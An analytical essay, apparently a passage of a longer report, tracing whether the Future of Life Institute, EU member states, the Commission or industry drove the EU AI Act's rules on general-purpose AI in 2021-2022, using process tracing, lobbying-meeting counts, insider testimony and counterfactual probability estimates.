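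The AI Office may not have enough staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office also gained new tasks in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Under the amended *Article 75*, the office alone supervises certain AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model. From 2 December 2026, the law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

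The amending law postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but it did not postpone the duties for model developers. Hiring tools and other systems on the list of sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). Under the Czech text, the ten-person firm might have had to comply while OpenAI waited for the Commission to adapt its requirements. Under the amended Act, developers instead already owe the firm information about their models, more than a year before the firm must meet the high-risk requirements.

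## Who drove the change: advocates, member states or the Commission

Different people may have caused the Slovenian exemption of November 2021, the French duties of May 2022 and the deferral that ministers adopted in December 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted developers to have duties, so its influence could explain the French text much more easily than the Slovenian one. The influence of large technology companies could explain the Slovenian text much more easily than the French one.

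### Process tracing

Political scientists often use process tracing to answer such questions. They take one event, list its possible causes, work out what evidence each cause would have left, and look for that evidence.

A lobbyist who first contacted a ministry after a draft had circulated cannot have caused the draft. Earlier contact is therefore a minimum requirement for showing influence, known as a hoop test, but it proves little because many lobbyists contact ministries and achieve nothing. Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, is hard to explain except by influence. For example, if a draft law repeated an odd mistake from a lobbyist's paper, the drafter had almost certainly used that paper. Most successful lobbying leaves no such evidence, so its absence does not rule anyone out.

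FLI and France both numbered their articles 4a, 4b and 4c. This is only weak evidence that France copied FLI, because any new rules between Articles 4 and 5 had to start at 4a. If France copied FLI, the probability of a match was perhaps 95%. If it didn't, the probability might still have been 60%. The first probability divided by the second is about 1.6, and multiplying the earlier odds of copying by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that France copied FLI should now think it is about 28%.

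No published document records a meeting between FLI and the French drafters in spring 2022. National diplomats in the Council do not have to declare such meetings, so the public documents would probably look the same whether or not the two sides had met.

If advocates drove a change, they should have reached the drafters before it was made, and the text may contain rules or phrases that only they had proposed. If member states drove it, some of them should have asked for it earlier in writing. If the Commission drove it, its officials should have supplied a paper or drafting help before the presidency acted. The change could also have come from industry pressure, in which case industry should have requested the same rule earlier, or from progress in AI, in which case officials should have cited new systems.

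The table shows whether such evidence was found, was missing from the public documents where it would be expected, or was unavailable because the relevant documents are unpublished or may never have existed.

| Expected evidence | Slovenian exemption, November 2021 | French duties, May 2022 | Deferral, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates had earlier contact with the drafters | Unavailable | Partly found: FLI had been in touch with France by January, but the subject is unknown | Unavailable |
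| The text contains advocates' distinctive wording | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Governments asked for the change in writing | Found: Spain and Slovakia | Partly found: Estonia in autumn 2021; replies from spring 2022 unavailable | Absent from Italy's comments; mostly unavailable |
| The Commission supplied a paper or drafting help | Unavailable | Unavailable; support recorded four days after the text | Unavailable |
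| Companies asked for the same rule | Unavailable; contacts with governments found | Absent: Google opposed the text | Requests to drop the duties found; requests to defer them absent |
| Officials cited new AI systems | Found: Estonia cited GPT-3 | Absent from the French paper | Only a general reference to technological developments |

### How the subject entered the drafts

*AI Act at risk* (2023), a chronology by the law firm Taylor Wessing, begins with calls for regulation in August 2021 and places Slovenia's article "shortly afterwards". That order is correct, but governments sent the Slovenian presidency their written comments between the two. The requests from Spain and Slovakia are enough to explain the exemption, whether or not anyone in the presidency had read the August submissions.

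Advocates may still have drawn officials' attention to the subject. Article 52a roughly met the Cambridge researchers' request to cover high-risk uses, since it treated the company that chose such a use as the provider. But if FLI's submission started the discussion in the Council, the immediate result was the opposite of what FLI wanted.

The wording of Spain's and Slovakia's comments may be a clue to who drove the change. According to *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), people rarely used the concept of a general-purpose AI system before the EU began work on the Act. Yet both countries used "general purpose" in their comments before Slovenia had circulated its article. They may have heard the phrase at a workshop or from the Commission officials who presented the proposal. But it is an ordinary expression in computing, and officials in the two countries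 could easily have chosen it independently.

Technology companies also had access to officials that year. Minutes that Schyns obtained show that Microsoft discussed the AI proposal, including its possible effects on start-ups, with Roberto Viola of the Commission's digital department in July 2021. On 11 October, while governments were writing their comments, Facebook told Commissioner Thierry Breton's office that it was in touch with member states and members of Parliament about the Act. These contacts came early enough to have influenced the exemption, but the published extracts do not mention general-purpose systems. A company paper from before November asking for the exemption would be much stronger evidence.

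Progress in AI made general-purpose systems an issue, but it does not explain very well when they entered the negotiations. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for ten months when the Commission published a proposal without rules for such systems, and GPT-3 was still the standard example in autumn 2021. In between, national officials read the proposal closely and found that "intended purpose" did not fit a system of this kind. The comments from Slovakia and Estonia both start from that problem.

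### Why France chose duties

FLI greeted the French text as a success. In the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) reported the news under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and added that FLI had called for this change ever since the EU released its first draft. The headline was largely right that France agreed with FLI, but Jones did not write that FLI had persuaded anyone in the French government.

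The newsletter describes a workshop on general-purpose AI that FLI held with Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute just before the French text came out. The workshop was for assistants in the European Parliament, who do not draft the Council's texts. The newsletter mentions no meeting with the French drafters. This is slight evidence against direct influence, because a newsletter for supporters would have been a natural place to mention one, but lobbyists who want to keep working with officials may prefer not to advertise such meetings.

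A later and slightly stronger claim of credit appears on the Future of Life Institute's staff page for Risto Uuk, which credits Uuk with having "contributed to shaping" the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Organisations have an interest in describing their staff's work generously, and the claim is hard to disprove, since anyone who sends legislators a draft article can be said to have contributed. The claim also covers more than the events of 2022, because the tier for models with systemic risk did not exist until the negotiations of late 2023.

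The evidence that France was responding to governments is stronger. In its progress report of 16 May, the Council of the EU said that the French presidency based its drafts on written comments, including comments on Articles 30 to 85 that most delegations had sent at the end of January. Slovenia's Article 52a fell within that range. The Future of Life Institute also described France as reviewing governments' comments. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate governments' role, so this account is more credible than its claims about itself.

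If governments objected to the exemption in January, they did so before FLI's March paper and before its president, Max Tegmark, spoke at a hearing in Parliament. FLI's public campaign would then have come too late to start the change, although its earlier private contacts might not have. But France asked again for comments on Articles 40 to 55a on 24 March, three days after the hearing, and governments could have used FLI's arguments in their replies. Those replies don't seem to have been published. If several of them repeated FLI's examples or its demand for compliance with Article 15, the case for FLI's influence would be much stronger.

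The French presidency also had its own reason to revisit Article 52a, which left one company in the supply chain with no duties. The presidency had been rewriting the division of responsibilities throughout the law, with new provisions on cooperation between providers and users, and Article 4b extended this work to one more kind of company. It would have had to consider Article 52a during that work even if no campaigner had complained about it.

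Governments and advocates are harder to separate than the table suggests. FLI's staff had spoken to Estonia at some point before February 2022, and Estonia had asked more clearly than any other government for general-purpose systems to be covered. If FLI suggested that request, both influenced the Council, FLI through Estonia. Signs of good relations include a panel in Tallinn on 12 May 2022, where Tegmark appeared with the Estonian government's chief information officer, and Uuk's current seat on an Estonian government advisory board on AI. But the panel took place about half a year after Estonia sent its comments and one day before the French text, so it cannot have caused either.

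The Commission's role is the least documented. It expressed support on 17 May, after the draft was finished, and no published paper shows whether its officials had helped to write it.

### What copying looked like in Parliament

The European Parliament is a useful comparison because its members have to submit amendments with exact wording. They had submitted thousands by their June 2022 deadline, and Schyns describes several on general-purpose AI.

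The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists proposed that general-purpose systems "shall not, by themselves only" make anyone subject to the regulation. That wording comes from Slovenia's Article 52a, and it is awkward enough that two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently.

The liberal Renew group, by contrast, wanted the original developers to comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15, the one article that Tegmark had told Parliament general-purpose systems should meet. Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead rapporteurs, belonged to Renew and was at the hearing. The match is fairly distinctive, since a drafter could have picked many other combinations of requirements from the high-risk chapter. If Renew took the idea from FLI, it kept the part that was easiest for developers and left out FLI's demand that they also meet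 the remaining requirements as far as possible.

The centre-right European People's Party chose risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its list resembled the French one, which had circulated a few weeks earlier. The Greens and the Left went further than FLI or France and wanted any system with indeterminate uses to count as high-risk.

Parliament's later definition is also closer to FLI's than the Council's is. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that Parliament described a system that people can adapt to many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". FLI's definition had likewise included unintended purposes, while France's had depended solely on what the provider intended.

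There are plausible signs of FLI's influence in Parliament, where it had spoken at a hearing and trained assistants, but no comparable sign in the French text. This makes it less likely that the French drafters worked from FLI's paper, although they could have accepted its general argument and written the rules themselves.

### Why the duties survived in deferred form

The Czech presidency circulated the text containing the deferral on 23 September 2022, so any explanation for the deferral must lie before that date. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* reports that the provisions adopted in December were unchanged from the September text. The deferral was unchanged, but the presidency had added fines and changed some starting dates in the meantime.

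The complaints from Google and OpenAI, and the governments that had wanted no rules in May, help to explain why the Czech presidency looked for a compromise, but not why it chose an implementing act. It had already used that device in July without needing a company to suggest it. A company paper from the summer asking for this particular solution would be clear evidence that industry influenced the choice.

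The survival of the duties needs a separate explanation. Belgium and Denmark were proposing improvements to them in October, which suggests that at least some governments wanted the rules to work. FLI's joint letter with other civil-society groups came on 25 October, too late to affect the choice of an implementing act, but it may have encouraged governments that already supported the duties. The ambassadors approved the text unanimously three and a half weeks later, so the duties were probably not in much danger.

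The Czech text moved closer to FLI's draft in one respect. France had selected particular requirements, while Czechia referred to the whole chapter, including logs and human oversight, as FLI had. This is a weak sign of FLI's influence, because a simpler explanation is that the drafters no longer needed to choose among the requirements once the Commission was going to adapt them.

### What lobbying numbers can show

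Schyns tried to measure lobbyists' access to Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory gathered the meetings that members had reported by 16 January 2023, with help from Parltrack, a service that collects parliamentary data. It classed a meeting as being about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI. Schyns counted 1,012 such meetings with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them, and civil society, academics and think tanks together for about a quarter.

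Google had 28 meetings, the consumer organisation BEUC 18, Microsoft 14 and EDRi 11. The last four organisations in the top ten had nine each. FLI was not in the top ten, so it had at most eight reported meetings.

These figures are a reason to doubt that FLI had unusual access to members, but they have large gaps. Only the members leading work on a bill had to report their meetings, and some did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Assistants did not have to report anything. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because assistants do the drafting. FLI's workshop in May 2022 was for assistants, so the figures probably do not include it.

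Lobbying meetings tilted further towards business after ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry and trade associations had 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that MEPs reported in 2023, up to mid-October, while civil society had about one in ten. Of the 97 meetings that senior Commission officials reported, 84 were with business, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The organisation campaigns against corporate influence, so it has a stake in how readers interpret these numbers, but it took them from the institutions' own registers.

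More meetings do not necessarily mean more influence. In May 2022, the Council moved against what Google wanted, even though companies almost certainly had more contact with governments than campaigners did. Companies may also hold more meetings because they are losing. The surge in meetings in March 2023, for example, came when Parliament's negotiators proposed the high-risk label that the companies feared.

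Academic research on lobbying over the Act has tended to examine what different groups wanted, or why the negotiators softened some rules in December 2023. Researchers often estimate influence by comparing each group's wishes with the final text, but this method can't show who influenced France. FLI, ALLAI and the Estonian government all wanted duties on developers, and France proposed them. The comparison would therefore give all three the same credit, even if France had listened to only one of them or to none.

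### What insiders remember

Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting of the Commission's proposal and left the Commission in July 2024. In *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an IESE Insight interview from that summer, Mazzini said that the proposal had no rules for foundation models and that Parliament and the Council added some "with the emergence of ChatGPT". This account omits the work of three Council presidencies on general-purpose systems. Mazzini may have meant only rules on models, not systems, in which case the statement is correct.

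The same gap appears in Mazzini's slides for an August 2025 talk, which summarise how each institution changed the proposal. He listed the regulation of foundation models under Parliament. Under the Council, he listed a narrower scope, more emphasis on innovation, legal certainty and national security, but nothing on general-purpose AI.

In September 2025, Mazzini told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that ChatGPT had put legislators under enormous time pressure. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which reports the interview, the Council was a week away from finalising its draft when ChatGPT appeared. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon similarly took Mazzini to mean that many people in the EU had panicked. But the draft already contained Articles 4a to 4c by then, so this account supports the view that ChatGPT came too late to shape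 them.

Mazzini's criticism of the finished law affects how much weight the account deserves. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Mazzini complained that Parliament and the Council "kept adding" to the proposal when they should have refined it. By 2025 Mazzini wanted legislators to stop the Act or change it substantially. The case for doing so is stronger if legislators were reacting in panic to a chatbot than if they had spent a year discussing the issue in working-party meetings.

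Even so, Mazzini's testimony makes it slightly less likely that the Commission wrote the French text. He said he wanted a limited list of uses and a law that did less, and Article 4b fits neither aim. If his own team had proposed the article, he would probably have mentioned or defended it. The effect is only slight because other Commission officials could have helped the French without sharing his views.

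FLI appears in this version of events for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The slides include that call, and Silicon Continent mentions the letter as part of the alarm that followed ChatGPT. The Council had adopted its position more than three months before the letter.

In November 2023, France and Germany wanted the planned approach to foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* quotes Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, as saying that the Act then had a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance of passing. Zenner had been in the room, but was speaking during the negotiation, when it suited Parliament to make the danger sound serious. The episode still shows that large governments could threaten the whole law over this subject,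 though none of them is known to have tried in 2022.

These accounts mostly concern 2023, when ministers, chief executives and journalists were all following the subject. In May 2022 only a working party and a few specialists were dealing with it, which may be why so many people who lived through the negotiations date its start to ChatGPT.

### If FLI had not campaigned

If FLI had stayed out of the negotiations, it would not have opened a Brussels office, published papers on the Act, or spoken to governments or Parliament, and there would have been no joint letter in October 2022. ALLAI, EDRi, the Cambridge researchers, the companies and the governments would still have acted as they did, except where FLI had influenced them.

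France would almost certainly have reopened Article 52a, with an estimated probability of about 95%. The working party examined the Slovenian text on 11 January as part of its normal work, and the presidency was redrafting nearly every other article.

It is less certain that France would have made developers meet some of the high-risk requirements. It could have restored the bans and disclosure duties but otherwise kept the exemption, or it could have required developers only to inform their customers. Under the second option, the ten-person firm with the CV-screening tool would have had a right to information about GPT-3, but OpenAI would not have had to check its training data.

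Even without FLI, several things would still have pushed France towards the stricter rule. Estonia had asked for general-purpose systems to be covered, though possibly with FLI's encouragement. ALLAI had already made the argument about small companies that FLI borrowed. The presidency wanted to divide responsibilities fairly along the value chain, and the Commission was willing to support that. Most of the developers were American, and France did not yet have Mistral to protect.

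However, some governments wanted no rules for general-purpose AI, and Parliament's lead negotiators had proposed none in April. FLI was the most persistent campaigner on the subject, and without it officials might have heard the case for duties less often and in less detail. On balance, there is perhaps a 75 to 90% chance that France would have chosen such duties without FLI's campaign.

Multiplying by 95% gives a roughly 70 to 85% chance that France would have proposed duties on developers even without FLI, which leaves a 15 to 30% chance that the change depended on FLI. These figures are judgements, and the unpublished comments from spring 2022 could raise or lower them substantially.

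The Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably made little difference to when France acted. France, which held the Council presidency, wanted a complete first draft before ministers met on 3 June and left general-purpose systems until last, so any duties it proposed for them would probably have come in May.

FLI probably had even less effect on the wording, since the French articles show little sign of copying. It may have influenced a detail such as the position of the new articles, but there is perhaps a one in ten chance that an important rule in the text came from its paper.

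If France had kept the exemption, Czechia could still have replaced it. By then the Greens and the Left in Parliament wanted strict rules, and image generators were making the subject more familiar. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, published during the negotiations, opens with GPT-3, DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion and says that anyone following technology news had probably heard of such systems. But Czechia wanted a quick agreement and would have had less reason to start a new dispute. If there was an even chance that Czechia would have added duties, the probability that ministers adopted some in December 2022 rises to about 85 to 92%.

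If all the advocates had been absent, and not only FLI, officials would have had no ALLAI paper on small companies, no Cambridge submission and no pressure from digital-rights groups. Governments could have thought of the same arguments themselves, since ministers were already worried about small companies in October 2021 and Estonia had noticed the problem with GPT-3. But nobody outside government would have been answering the companies, and the chance of French duties might have fallen to between 55 and 80%. Advocates as a group were therefore more likely to have been necessary than FLI alone, because ALLAI and others could have made much of FLI's case without it.
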